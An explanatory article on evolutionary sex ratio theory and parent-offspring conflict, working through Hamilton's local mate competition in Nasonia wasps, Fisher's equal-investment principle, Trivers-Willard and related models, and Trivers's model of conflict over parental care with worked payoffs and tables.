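# Sex Ratios and Parent–Offspring Conflict: How Well Strategic Reasoning About Organisms Predicts, and Why

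## What it means to ask what an organism would choose

In evolutionary biology, sex ratio theory predicts how parents divide their reproduction between sons and daughters. Parent–offspring conflict theory predicts how much care parents will give and how much more their young will try to get. Biologists in both fields ask what an animal would do if it wanted to leave as many descendants as possible, then predict that it will do that.

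A standard example is *Nasonia vitripennis*, a tiny wasp whose larvae grow inside fly pupae and kill them. The sons emerge first. Their wings are vestigial, so they stay near the exit hole and mate with the females as they emerge. The daughters mate once and fly off to look for new pupae. According to the University of Maryland's *Parasitoid Sex Ratios*, an undated student laboratory guide, a female that has a pupa to herself produces 5–25% sons, while one that arrives after a rival may produce up to 100%.

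The mating habits suggest why. The sons of a lone mother can mate only with their sisters, and a few sons are enough for all of them. Any further son takes the place of a daughter and adds nothing. When another female's daughters are growing up in the same pupa, an extra son can win matings with them, so he becomes worth producing. Biologists use the term "local mate competition" for related males competing for mates where they were born. Hamilton (1967), in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, turned the argument into a formula. If *n* females lay equal broods in a patch, the proportion of sons in each brood should be (*n* − 1)/2*n*. This gives 0.25 for two females and 0.45 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as *n* grows. For one female it gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise the daughters. Nobody had tested those numbers when Hamilton published them, although an entomologist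 had reported the rise in sons a year earlier.

### The procedure, worked for two wasps

Strategic reasoning here means predicting a trait by asking what an agent in the organism's position would choose to maximise its fitness. The method is to list the options, define the payoff, find the strategy that no alternative beats, and compare that strategy with what the animals do.

When two females lay equal-sized broods in one pupa, each female's options are sex ratios, given as the proportion of sons among her eggs, from 0 to 1. This proportion is *x* for one female and *y* for the other.

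The payoff is fitness, meaning an individual's expected contribution of offspring, or of gene copies, to later generations. A bird expected to raise six chicks to breeding age is fitter than a neighbour expected to raise four, even if a hawk takes all six. For the wasps, the sex ratio among thirty eggs changes the expected number of grandchildren but not the number of offspring. Hamilton therefore measured a female's fitness as the number of her daughters plus the number of matings her sons win, because each daughter and each mating leads to one brood in the next generation.

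If the size of a brood is 1, the female using *x* has 1 − *x* daughters. Her sons make up *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the males in the pupa, and 2 − *x* − *y* females are available to them. Her payoff is

(1 − *x*) + (2 − *x* − *y*) · *x*/(*x* + *y*),

which simplifies to 1 − 2*x* + 2*x*/(*x* + *y*).

The third step is to differentiate with respect to *x*, which gives √*y* − *y* as the best reply to a rival who uses *y*. If a quarter of the rival's offspring are sons, the best reply is ½ − ¼, which is also a quarter, and no other ratio above zero is the best reply to itself. A quarter is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone follows it. Hamilton called it "unbeatable"; John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the ESS a few years later.

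| Her own proportion of sons | Rival lays ¼ sons | Rival lays ½ sons |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| ½ | 1.33 | 1.00 |

A quarter does better in both columns, so it spreads when rare and persists when common. When a quarter-layer and a half-layer share a pupa, the half-layer does better, 1.33 to 1.17. Her strategy still dies out, because its spread depends on how she does relative to all females in the population, and most of those are quarter-layers sharing with other quarter-layers and getting 1.50.

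The answer therefore depends heavily on the second step, the choice of payoff. Hamilton showed that if the payoff were outscoring one's neighbour, the answer would be half sons. If it were the pair's joint output, the answer would be almost no sons, since the pair's total then approaches 4, compared with 3 when both lay a quarter sons. Ordinary individual fitness gives a quarter, midway between the two. Counting the sons and daughters of real wasps, the fourth step, therefore provides evidence about which of these payoffs selection tracks.

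The procedure doesn't require the wasp to do any of this. Hamilton remarked, of a slightly more complicated version of the game, that one can reach the answer by imagining each female considering the intelligent policy of the other, or "more realistically" by supposing that the species gradually "learned" the behaviour through natural selection. Both methods give the same number. The philosopher Samir Okasha makes the point with honeybees in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022). Workers eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist might say that they do it because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. On Okasha's reading, "want" describes what the behaviour evolved to achieve, and the bee itself has no such desire. Whether successful prediction could ever support a stronger claim about an animal's goals is a separate question.

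### Relatives

Counting a female's own descendants is enough for the two wasps, but not when an animal's behaviour changes how many offspring its relatives have, as it usually does in families.

Relatedness is the probability, above the population average, that two individuals share a gene copy. We subtract the average because a gene that everyone carries gives nobody an advantage. A gene in one of two full siblings came from the mother with probability ½, and if it did, she passed the same copy to the other sibling with probability ½. The same is true for the father, so the total is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. For half siblings who share only a mother, the father's term is zero, which leaves ¼.

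Relatedness is more complicated to calculate in wasps, bees and ants because their sex is determined by haplodiploidy, in which fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons. A *Nasonia* female lays a son by withholding sperm from the egg. Her mate also developed from an unfertilised egg, so he has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. Full sisters therefore share all the genes they got from their father and, on average, half of those they got from their mother, which makes their relatedness ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

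Hamilton (1964) had used relatedness to widen the idea of fitness. He observed that a gene for parental care spreads because each offspring has a half chance of carrying it, and that a full sibling is just as closely related. His measure, inclusive fitness, counts the offspring an individual produces by its own efforts, plus its effects on the reproduction of relatives, each weighted by relatedness. Under Hamilton's rule, which follows from this measure, selection favours an act when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the actor, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *r* the relatedness between them. Suppose that helping costs an animal one offspring and gives its sibling three more. The help should evolve between full siblings, where *rb* is ½ × 3 = 1.5, but not between half siblings, where it is ¼ × 3 = 0.75.

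Parental investment is anything a parent does for one offspring that reduces what it can do for others, such as feeding a chick a caterpillar that another chick could have eaten. Facultative adjustment occurs when an individual changes the sex ratio of its offspring in response to its own circumstances, as when a wasp lays more sons on finding a rival's eggs. If a fixed ratio evolves instead, each female lays the same proportion of sons wherever she is, and only the population changes, over generations. Strategic reasoning applies to both cases, but facultative adjustment provides a much better test because an experimenter can change the circumstances in an afternoon and see whether the same kind of female responds.

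### The phenotypic gambit

The third step of the procedure finds the strategy that would win if it arose. This makes the large assumption that the animal's genes and nervous system can produce that strategy. In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen named this assumption the phenotypic gambit. Biologists who make the gambit reason as if the simplest imaginable genetics controlled the trait, so that each strategy breeds true and mutation produces every strategy often enough for it to have a chance to spread. They are betting that the real genetics and mechanism, though nearly always more complicated, will not prevent the best strategy from evolving.

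Asking what an organism would choose can give the wrong answer because inheritance can prevent everyone from having the best combination of genes. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria and are mostly healthy, but when two of them have children, some of their children can inherit two copies or none, even if it would be best for everyone to have exactly one.

Hamilton partly measured the error that the gambit introduces in the case of the wasps. His formula ignores haplodiploidy and gives a ratio of 0.25 for two females. When he simulated that case on a computer with haplodiploid inheritance, he found that the unbeatable ratio lay between 0.205 and 0.215. He admitted that he did not understand why it was lower. Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, later derived the equilibrium for both kinds of inheritance. Shuker, Pen and colleagues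 (2005), in *Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition*, give the haplodiploid version as (*n* − 1)(2 − *p*)/*n*(4 − *p*), where *p* is the average level of inbreeding. When two equal broods mix at random, half the females mate with a brother, so *p* is ½ and the formula gives 0.214, inside Hamilton's interval. Ignoring the genetics therefore put the first answer out by about four percentage points, which is tolerable for most purposes.

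Treating the mother as the chooser would give a badly wrong prediction if something else controlled the sex ratio. Hamilton also worked out what happens when genes on a male's sex chromosomes bias which of his sperm succeed. With two females to a patch, the ratio is one half if the Y chromosome is in control and about 0.07 if the X is, a sevenfold difference under the same ecology. A biologist who asks what the organism would choose is therefore assuming that there is one chooser and that they have picked the right one. In *Nasonia* the mother is a good candidate, since she controls whether sperm reaches the egg.

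Biologists predicted the sex ratios of the wasp *Nasonia* while knowing almost nothing about the mechanism behind them, and much of that mechanism is still unknown. Pannebakker, Watt and colleagues (2011), in *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, write that selection on sex allocation (the division of reproductive resources between sons and daughters) is perhaps better understood than selection on any other trait, but that knowledge of the genes has not kept up. They found one region on chromosome 2 associated with the sex ratio and three more weakly associated regions on chromosomes 3 and 5. *Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation* describes an experiment in which females laid eggs with three different numbers of competitors present. The experiment found no change in gene activity in the females' heads that went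 with the change in sex ratio, and the paper concluded that the explanation must lie in the wasps' neurobiology.

Some biologists think this approach rests on a mistake. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, Grafen describes a disagreement between biologists who assume that selection brings organisms close to maximum fitness and those who hold, on theoretical grounds, that selection doesn't maximise fitness in any usable sense of the term. He tries to reconcile the two sides mathematically. Most people who make the gambit defend it without waiting for a proof, by pointing to predictions that came true, so their defence depends heavily on what counts as a successful prediction.

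### What counts as a predictive success

A clever theorist who already knows how an animal behaves can usually find a reason why it should behave that way, so it matters whether the prediction came before the data. The wasp formula has a mixed record on this. Wylie (1966), in *Some Mechanisms That Affect the Sex Ratio of Nasonia vitripennis*, reported that females fertilise a smaller share of their eggs on pupae that another female has already attacked, and also when other females get in their way. Hamilton knew this work and discussed it, so on the published record he explained the direction of the effect after the fact and predicted only the numbers.

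Predicting a number correctly is stronger evidence for a theory than predicting a direction, because a sex ratio that changes can only go up or down, and a guess would be right half the time. Wylie's numbers did not fit Hamilton's model. With both kinds of crowding together, his females laid 59% sons, against 20% in the controls, but Hamilton's formula, (*n* − 1)/2*n*, never exceeds a half for any number of females. Hamilton acknowledged this and claimed agreement in direction only. He pointed out that his model left out extra deaths in crowded pupae and differences in the number of eggs each female lays, and that Wylie's wasps were not fresh from the wild. Later versions of the theory let the broods differ in size, and a latecomer who adds only a few eggs to a large brood may then do best by laying only sons. This revision is sensible, but a revision made to fit one set of results needs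 to be tested against new results before it counts in the theory's favor.

The most demanding test is whether rival explanations predicted the same thing, and several rivals also predict more sons when females are crowded. Wylie found that more female than male larvae die in overcrowded pupae, which would raise the proportion of sons among the survivors even if mothers adjusted nothing. He had to prevent the overcrowding to show that mothers adjusted too. A jostled female might also simply fail to fertilise some eggs, which would then become sons. And a female who is short of sperm will lay extra sons whether or not other females are present. *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp* (Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in *Nasonia*. Hamilton's theory predicts that a quarter of the offspring will be sons with two females, a third with three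 and three eighths with four. None of the rivals gives any reason to expect those proportions, so data that matched them would favour Hamilton's theory over all three, which an increase in sons alone can't do.

The predicted direction of an effect can still be good evidence if it is unusual enough. Shuker and colleagues predicted that a female who lays in two pupae in the same patch, one fresh and one already holding a rival's eggs, would put a larger share of sons in the pupa the rival had used. Sons in the fresh pupa emerge after most of the rival's daughters have mated and left. The wasps did lay different ratios in the two pupae, in the predicted direction, and a shortage of sperm would not obviously explain why one female treated two neighbouring pupae differently.

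## Sex ratio theory: equal investment and the reasons to depart from it

As more females share a patch, the proportion of sons given by Hamilton's formula approaches one half, which is roughly the proportion in most species with separate sexes. The explanation for that proportion is older than Hamilton's work, and his formula modifies it.

Gardner (2023), in *The rarer-sex effect*, traces the problem to John Arbuthnot, who argued in 1710 that the nearly equal numbers of men and women were evidence of divine providence, since they gave everyone a chance of a spouse of suitable age. In the first edition of *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin explained the balance by natural selection instead. He reasoned that if a species produced too many males, some would never mate. Pairs that produced fewer males and more females would waste fewer offspring, and their descendants would inherit the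 tendency. The argument works for monogamous species. But where one male mates with many females, every female may find a mate even when males are scarce, and Darwin could see no waste for selection to reduce. He withdrew the argument in the second edition (1874), saying that the problem was "so intricate that it is safer to leave its solution for the future".

Darwin had counted wasted offspring, but solving the problem required counting grandchildren. Düsing did this with a few lines of algebra in *Die Regulierung des Geschlechtsverhaltnisses* (1884). He showed that in a population with twice as many males as females, a mother with three daughters to each son has 7/5 as many grandchildren as a mother with three sons to each daughter. Seger and Stubblefield, in *Models of sex ratio evolution*, think this may be the first mathematical model in evolutionary biology. Düsing's purpose differed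 slightly from that of later biologists, because he thought that parents respond to a shortage of one sex among the adults around them by producing more of it.

R. A. Fisher restated the argument in two pages of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), without using equations or crediting anyone, and biologists usually call it Fisher's principle. He had probably read a version that John Austin Cobb, a former solicitor with no academic post, published in *The Eugenics Review* in 1914. Gardner notes that the same issue carried two book reviews by Fisher.

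### Why the rarer sex returns more

Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation together have exactly as many offspring as the females. If there are fewer males than females, each male has more offspring on average than each female.

Suppose 20 males and 80 females breed, and each female has 10 young. The 20 males father all 800 young, an average of 40 each. A mother in the previous generation therefore got, on average, 40 grandchildren from each son and 10 from each daughter. The table compares four mothers who each had 10 offspring, first in this population and then in one where 50 males and 50 females breed.

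| Her ten offspring | Grandchildren, 20 males and 80 females | Grandchildren, 50 males and 50 females |
|---|---|---|
| 10 daughters | 100 | 100 |
| 2 sons, 8 daughters | 160 | 100 |
| 5 sons, 5 daughters | 250 | 100 |
| 10 sons | 400 | 100 |

When males are scarce, a mother whose offspring match the population's sex ratio has 160 grandchildren, and any mother with a larger share of sons has more. If her sons and daughters inherit the tendency to have more sons, males become more common each generation, and the advantage of having sons shrinks until it disappears when the sexes are equal in number. If males were more common than females, the same process would favor daughters.

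This argument also holds under polygamy. If five of the 20 males father all 800 young, the average is still 40 per male. A mother can't know in advance whether her son will be one of the five, so selection on her sex ratio depends on the average.

Deaths after parental care has ended make no difference either. If half of all sons die before they can breed, each survivor has twice as many mates, so the average number of mates per newborn son stays the same. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini pointed this out in 1908, although a separate mistake then led him to reject the theory. A lopsided adult sex ratio is therefore no evidence against the theory, which concerns how parents divide their resources between sons and daughters. *The costs of reproduction can and do differ between the sexes* (Pannell 2025) criticises a botanist for overlooking this and inferring that male and female plants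 must invest equally in their own reproduction. It cites a survey of 243 plant species in which about half had adult sex ratios indistinguishable from 1:1. Most of the others had more males than females. The usual causes of bias were sex differences in mortality or clonal growth, which arise long after the mother has made her seeds.

Shaw and Mohler wrote the payoff in its standard form in 1953. If a parent has *m* sons and *f* daughters, and the population averages are *M* and *F*, the parent's fitness is

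*W* = ½(*m*/*M* + *f*/*F*).

This is the parent's share of all sons plus its share of all daughters, scaled so that an average parent scores 1. Each share counts for half because fathers and mothers each supply half the genes of the next generation. In the population with 20 males and 80 females, a parent with five sons and five daughters scores ½(5/2 + 5/8), or 1.56, which is the table's 250 divided by 160. Gardner gives Shaw and Mohler little credit because Düsing had counted grandchildren seventy years earlier, but most later models start from Shaw and Mohler's equation.

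### Expenditure, indifference and growth

Fisher stated the result in terms of parental investment, which matters whenever one sex takes more to raise. Suppose a daughter takes one unit of resources to raise, a son takes two, and each parent has twelve units. If the typical family had four of each, sons and daughters would have equal reproductive success, and a parent who raised only daughters would have twelve offspring where others had eight. Daughters would therefore become more common until the typical family had three sons and six daughters. Each son would then have twice the reproductive success of a daughter but take twice the resources, so no parent could gain by changing. Selection would have equalised investment in the two sexes, at six units each, and left twice as many daughters as sons. Seger and Stubblefield, who work through the reverse case in which daughters take more to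 raise, report that the prediction has held up well in wasps and bees whose sexes differ in size.

Equal investment refers only to what parents invest before parental care ends. Boys die in childhood more often than girls, so at historical death rates the average newborn boy received less food and care in total than the average newborn girl. Cobb and Fisher both thought this explained why slightly more boys than girls are born.

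Fisher's argument for equal expenditure also assumes, though he didn't say so, that the returns on sons and on daughters follow the same kind of curve, for example by both rising in proportion to what the parent spends. Gardner shows that if a parent's success through sons rises as the power *a* of the amount spent on them, and success through daughters as the power *b*, the stable share of spending on sons is *a*/(*a* + *b*). With proportional returns on both, *a* and *b* are 1 and the share is a half. If sons bring steeply diminishing returns, with *a* at ½ and *b* still at 1, it falls to a third. Proportional returns are a reasonable assumption for an insect that gives every egg the same provisions and then leaves. They are a much less safe assumption for a bird or mammal that has a few young and cares for them for months, so finding unequal spending in deer would not by itself refute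 Fisher's argument.

At the equilibrium, every individual sex ratio does equally well. In the right-hand column of the table, for example, ten sons bring 100 grandchildren, and so do ten daughters. The theory therefore predicts the population's overall sex ratio but not each family's, so half the parents could have only sons and the other half only daughters. (In a very small population this isn't quite true, because one family can noticeably shift the overall ratio.) Selection is also weak close to the equilibrium. Seger and Stubblefield calculate that when a population invests 49% of its resources in sons, a parent who invests 50% does only 0.04% better than average, and one who invests everything in sons does 2% better.

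A 1:1 sex ratio is rather poor evidence for equal-investment theory. In mammals, half the sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y, so about half the young would be male whether or not selection was holding the ratio there. A better test is to push a population's sex ratio away from 1:1 and see whether it returns, as experimenters have done in the laboratory.

The equilibrium doesn't maximise population growth. In the example, 80 females produce 800 young and 50 females produce 500, so a population that evolves from the first state to the second loses three eighths of its output. A farmer who wants as many lambs as possible keeps a few rams and many ewes. Predicting sex ratios from what would be best for the species would similarly give an excess of females wherever one male can serve many, and that prediction would usually be wrong.

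Robert MacArthur found in 1965 that, in many of these models, the number of males multiplied by the number of females is highest at the equilibrium. Among 100 offspring, 50 males and 50 females give a product of 2,500, while 20 males and 80 females give 1,600. If a son takes twice the resources of a daughter, a parent that can raise three sons and six daughters could instead raise four of each, or two sons and eight daughters. The first brood gives a product of 18, and the other two give 16. No parent benefits from a large product as such, which is a side effect of each parent doing as well as it can against the others.

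### Hamilton's formula for any number of foundresses

The argument so far assumes that sons compete for mates with the whole population. But in a fig or a fly pupa, they compete mostly with their brothers and a few neighbours. Biologists call the females that lay eggs in such a patch "foundresses". In Hamilton's model, as Gardner and Hardy (2020) describe it in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, *n* unrelated foundresses lay equally large broods in a patch. Their offspring mate at random within the patch, each daughter once and each son any number of times. The males then die, and the mated daughters leave to found new patches alongside females from the whole population.

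To find the unbeatable ratio, let one mutant foundress produce a proportion *x* of sons while the other *n* − 1 produce *y*. With a brood size of 1, the patch contains *T* = *x* + (*n* − 1)*y* sons and *n* − *T* daughters. The mutant has 1 − *x* daughters, and her sons win a share *x*/*T* of the matings, so her payoff is

(1 − *x*) + (*n* − *T*) · *x*/*T* = 1 − 2*x* + *nx*/*T*.

For two foundresses this is the payoff already worked for *Nasonia*. Differentiating with respect to *x*, and remembering that *T* contains *x*, gives

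−2 + *n*(*n* − 1)*y*/*T*².

The unbeatable ratio is again the best reply to itself, so *x* must equal *y*. Then *T* is *ny*, and the derivative becomes −2 + (*n* − 1)/*ny*. This is zero when *y* = (*n* − 1)/2*n*, which is Hamilton's formula. The second derivative is negative, so the point is a maximum and a foundress who departs from it in either direction does worse, whereas under Fisher's conditions she would do just as well.

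When two foundresses each produce a quarter sons, there are three females to each male. An extra son wins three matings, but he takes half of them from his own brothers, so his mother gains 1.5. She gives up a daughter, worth 1, and also loses half a mating, because that daughter would have mated with one of her sons half the time. The gain and the loss are both 1.5, so she gains nothing by changing her sex ratio. The bias towards daughters therefore arises because brothers compete with each other for mates and because sisters provide them with mates.

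Most of the wasps to which biologists apply the formula are haplodiploid, but haplodiploidy changes its predictions only when there is inbreeding. In an outbred population, a son, who has no father, is twice as closely related to his mother as a daughter is. But newborn females as a group contribute twice as much to the ancestry of later generations as newborn males do, because males pass genes only to daughters, so the two effects cancel. Hamilton got this wrong in 1964 and predicted that females should outnumber males by the golden ratio, about 1.618. He had corrected the mistake by 1971.

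Inbreeding upsets the balance. If a mother has mated with her brother, some of the genes that her daughters get from their father are copies of her own. Her sons have no father, so nothing changes for them, and daughters become relatively more valuable. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, write the correction as a separate factor, (1 + *F*)/(1 + 2*F*). Here *F* is the inbreeding coefficient, the probability that a female's two copies of a gene descend from a single ancestral copy. If every patch has *n* foundresses, *F* is 1/(4*n* − 3), and Hamilton's formula becomes

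(*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1)/*n*(4*n* − 1).

| Foundresses | Ordinary inheritance | Haplodiploid inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.303 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.350 |

When the number of foundresses varies from patch to patch, the factor (*n* − 1)/2*n* in the haplodiploid formula depends on the female's current patch, which she may be able to assess. *F* depends on how crowded her ancestors' patches were, which she can't assess. A species that usually has lone foundresses should therefore produce a smaller proportion of sons than an outbred species, even when both have two foundresses in the patch. With *F* at 0.6, for example, the predicted proportion for two foundresses falls to about 0.18. Biologists have used this difference to compare species of fig wasp.

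Gardner and Hardy refined the theory further for foundresses who are sisters. A female's sons then compete with her nephews for mates, so she gains less by having sons. For two haplodiploid sisters in a population where patches normally have two foundresses, the predicted proportion of sons drops from 0.214 to 0.036, assuming that females can recognise their sisters.

The zeros in the top row mean, in practice, just enough sons to mate with a lone foundress's daughters. Her payoff is 2 − 2*x*, which keeps rising as she replaces sons with daughters. But if she has no sons, her daughters leave unmated and she gets nothing. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that the males present can mate with all the females, however few males there are.

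A lone foundress needs enough sons to inseminate her daughters, and that number depends on how many females one male can inseminate and how many males are likely to die young. Greeff and Kjellberg report that lone fig wasp foundresses average 12% sons across 39 species. The available model of the minimum number of sons predicts a lower proportion for broods that large, and they conclude that current theory makes no testable prediction for a single foundress. A low proportion of sons from lone mothers is still good evidence for local mate competition in general, but it can't be used to test the formula.

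The same payoff shows how strongly selection acts. A lone foundress scores 1 if half her offspring are sons and 1.8 if a tenth are, so the bias towards daughters raises her payoff by 80%. Fine adjustments matter far less. In Greeff and Kjellberg's example of a fig with two foundresses, each laying 210 eggs, the best number of sons is 45, but a female who produces anywhere from 42 to 48 loses no more than about 0.1% of her fitness. The best number also varies in practice, because a female's neighbours may lay more or fewer eggs than average. An observed ratio ten percentage points from the prediction therefore counts against the formula, but a difference of one point does not.

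### When mothers differ

In Hamilton's model, foundresses adjust their sex ratio to the number of competitors. Other models deal with mothers who differ in health, in the food they can give their young, or in whether their grown offspring stay at home. Each model is easiest to follow as a graph with two curves, one for what a mother gains from sons and one for what she gains from daughters.

Robert Trivers and Dan Willard published the best-known of these models in 1973, with mammals in mind. Its horizontal axis is the mother's condition. A mother in good condition raises stronger young, and strength matters more to a son if males fight over females, since a strong male may father many offspring and a weak one none. A daughter will probably breed whether she is strong or weak. Both curves rise, but the sons' curve is steeper and crosses the daughters' curve from below. Mothers whose condition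 is below the crossing point should have daughters, and those above it should have sons.

The heights of the curves depend on what other mothers do, because all the sons together must have as many offspring as all the daughters. Suppose that 30 mothers are in good condition and 60 in poor condition, and each has one offspring. A son of a mother in good condition has four times as many offspring as a son of a mother in poor condition, but a daughter has only one and a half times as many. If all the mothers in good condition have sons, all those in poor condition have daughters, and the next generation numbers 120, then each son has four offspring and each daughter two. The table also shows how many grandchildren a single mother would have if she switched to the other sex.

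| Offspring | Mother in poor condition | Mother in good condition |
|---|---|---|
| One son | 1 | 4 |
| One daughter | 2 | 3 |

Neither kind of mother can gain by switching, yet the population puts twice as much into daughters as into sons. Fisher's prediction of equal expenditure therefore fails here, although his reasoning about shares still holds. Wild and West (2007), in *A Sex Allocation Theory for Vertebrates*, analyse a general version of this model, in which a mother's condition depends on the quality of the patch where she breeds. If daughters disperse fully, the population is never biased towards males, and at least one kind of mother produces only one sex.

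A population would refute the hypothesis if researchers had measured both curves and found the sons' curve steeper, but mothers in good condition had no more sons than the rest. The prediction would have failed, though the result wouldn't show whether the payoffs were incomplete or the mothers couldn't control the sex of their young. An overall excess of sons or daughters doesn't test the hypothesis, although people have often used it that way. Wild and West call this approach generally misguided, because the expected overall ratio depends on details of life history that are hard to measure.

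The curves also have to include benefits that a count of grandchildren misses, such as the advantage a daughter's young have from birth if she inherits her mother's rank or territory. Mothers in good condition may then do better to have daughters, the opposite of the original prediction. Wild and West found this reversal in their model when some daughters stayed at home and the extra benefit of good condition to sons was small. A supporter of the hypothesis can therefore explain either result after the fact, a serious weakness in field studies that never measured the curves.

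Eric Charnov's host-quality model has the same structure but applies to parasitoid wasps that lay a single egg in each host. The horizontal axis is host size, which limits how large the young wasp can grow. Large females carry more eggs than small ones, while small males can often mate about as well as large ones, so here the daughters' curve is steeper. Mothers should therefore put sons in small hosts and daughters in large ones.

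Charnov's more striking prediction is that whether a host counts as small or large depends on the other hosts available. Suppose that a daughter from a small host lays 10 eggs, one from a medium host 20 and one from a large host 40, and that sons mate equally well whatever the size of their host. The wasps are outbred, so the effects of haplodiploidy cancel. In each of the two populations below, mothers put sons in the smaller hosts and daughters in the larger.

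| Hosts available | Eggs per son | Eggs per daughter in the smaller host | Eggs per daughter in the larger host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 small, 40 medium | 13 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 medium, 40 large | 27 | 20 | 40 |

In the upper row, 40 daughters lay 800 eggs, and the 60 sons father an average of about 13 each. A medium host should get a daughter, because she would lay 20 eggs, more than the 13 a son would father. In the lower row, a son would father 27, so the same host should get a son.

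Finding more daughters in large hosts would only weakly support the model, because female larvae might die more often in small ones. The relative prediction, that the sex a mother puts in a medium host depends on which other hosts are around, is much harder to explain away. It would fail if wasps put the same sex in medium hosts regardless, even after enough time to learn or evolve a response. The model as a whole would fail if host size benefited sons more than daughters and mothers still put daughters in the large hosts.

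Anne Clark proposed local resource competition in 1978 to explain an excess of sons in bushbabies, small nocturnal primates. Sons leave home, while daughters settle near their mother and compete with her and each other for food. Each additional son adds the same amount to the mother's fitness, since he tries to breed elsewhere, but each additional daughter adds less. If a territory can feed only one breeding daughter, a second adds nothing, and the mother should put the rest of her effort into sons. This is local mate competition with the sexes exchanged. In Wild and West's model, when no daughters disperse, selection always favours more investment in sons.

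It is hard to predict how many sons a given species should have under this hypothesis, but species in which fewer daughters leave home should have more male-biased offspring. The hypothesis would be in doubt if populations whose daughters stay home did not have a higher proportion of sons than others, after allowing for other influences on the sex ratio. It would also fail for a particular species if daughters stayed but did not reduce each other's breeding.

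In some social species, young of one sex stay at home and defend the territory or feed later broods. Biologists call the resulting advantage local resource enhancement. Seger and Stubblefield describe the help as returning part of the investment in raising the helper. If sons and daughters require the same investment but each son returns half of his by helping, the net investment in him is half that in a daughter, and equal net investment in the sexes means two sons for every daughter. On the graph, the curve for the helping sex starts out steeper and then flattens once the family has all the help it can use. A mother without helpers should therefore produce more of the helping sex than a mother who already has several.

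Experimenters could refute this by removing helpers, confirming that the parents then raised fewer young, and finding no change in the sex ratio of the next brood. They would need to measure the helpers' effect first, because competition and help predict opposite biases when one sex stays at home. A biologist who knows only that daughters stay could explain an excess of daughters as easily as a shortage.

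## Parent–offspring conflict: the model and the question of who wins

Most sex ratio models have a single decision-maker, the mother. Once her young hatch or are born, they can call, struggle and follow her, and this may change how much care they get. In 1974 Trivers argued that selection on the young favours more care than selection on the parent does.

Trivers's simplest case, as Godfray (1999) presents it in *Parent-Offspring Conflict*, is an animal that raises one offspring each season, with care from only one parent. Extra food improves the present offspring's chances but leaves the parent with less for later young. *B* is the benefit to the present offspring and *C* is the cost to the parent's other offspring, both measured in the same units of fitness.

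A parent is equally related to all its offspring, so a gene that acts in the parent is as likely to be in one as in another. Selection on parents therefore favours giving an offspring a little more food as long as its benefit, *B*, exceeds its siblings' loss, *C*. For the offspring, Hamilton's rule multiplies the siblings' loss by their relatedness to it, *r*, so selection favours taking a little more as long as *B* > *rC*. For full siblings, *r* = 1/2, so selection favours taking a meal even if the siblings lose almost twice as much as the eater gains.

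Parent and offspring disagree only when *B*/*C* lies between *r* and 1. Outside that range, Haig (2014) describes a harmony of interests in *Troubled sleep*. By either the parent's or the offspring's standard, a newborn that will die without milk should get it, and a grown animal that gains almost nothing from another meal should go without. Trivers expected the most conflict near independence, when the benefit of further care has shrunk but not disappeared.

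Suppose that *x* units of food bring a benefit of 2√*x* and a cost of *x*. Each further unit adds less benefit than the last but the same cost. The benefit rises at a rate of 1/√*x* and the cost at a rate of 1, so the parent does best where 1/√*x* = 1, at one unit. An offspring with full siblings does best where 1/√*x* = ½, at four units, and one with half siblings does best where 1/√*x* = ¼, at sixteen units.

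| Food given | Net gain to parent, *B* − *C* | Net gain to offspring with full siblings, *B* − ½*C* | Net gain to offspring with half siblings, *B* − ¼*C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 | −8 | 0 | 4 |

Trivers's rule applies to each additional unit, not to the total. At four units the total benefit equals the total cost, but the parent should have stopped at one. There is also a limit to how much the offspring should take. If it has full siblings and takes sixteen units, its loss through them cancels its own gain.

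The offspring's optimum in this example is 1/*r*², so genetically identical siblings (*r* = 1) would have the same optimum as the parent. The gap also depends on the shape of the curves. If the benefit rose steeply to some point and then levelled off, parent and offspring would both do best at that point, whatever the value of *r*. Godfray describes a 1995 experiment on herring gulls that found very similar optimal incubation temperatures for parents and offspring.

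### Siblings in the nest and siblings not yet born

Conflict between broods is over how much a parent invests in its present young and how much it reserves for later ones, while conflict within a brood is over how the parent divides its present investment among the young.

Suppose two chicks share ten units of food, and *x* units give a chick a benefit of 2√*x*. The parent does best by giving them five each. A chick that takes *x* leaves 10 − *x* for its sibling. If they are full siblings, the sibling's benefit counts half as much as the chick's own, so the chick does best when 2√*x* + √(10 − *x*) is highest, which is at eight units. If they are half siblings, the sibling's benefit counts a quarter as much, and the chick does best with about 9.4. The chicks can't both have eight units, so they are in conflict with each other as well as with the parent.

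A chick in the nest can defend its share, but only the parent's restraint protects the share of future siblings. A chick may also be related differently to its nestmates and to those future siblings. If a female is faithful within a season but changes mates between seasons, her chicks are full siblings of their nestmates and half siblings of next year's brood, so they should be more willing to take food at the expense of next year's chicks than at the expense of their nestmates.

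Haig applies the between-brood argument to human birth spacing. He cites figures from rural Senegal, where 16% of children died in their second year if their mother had another baby during that year, compared with 4% otherwise. The new baby may not have caused the whole difference, because mothers with closely spaced births may differ in other ways. If it did, delaying the birth would raise the older child's chance of surviving that year by 0.12, but the mother might have fewer surviving children later. The delay would benefit her if it reduced that number by less than 0.12 on average. It would benefit the older child if the reduction was less than 0.24 for full siblings, or 0.48 for half siblings.

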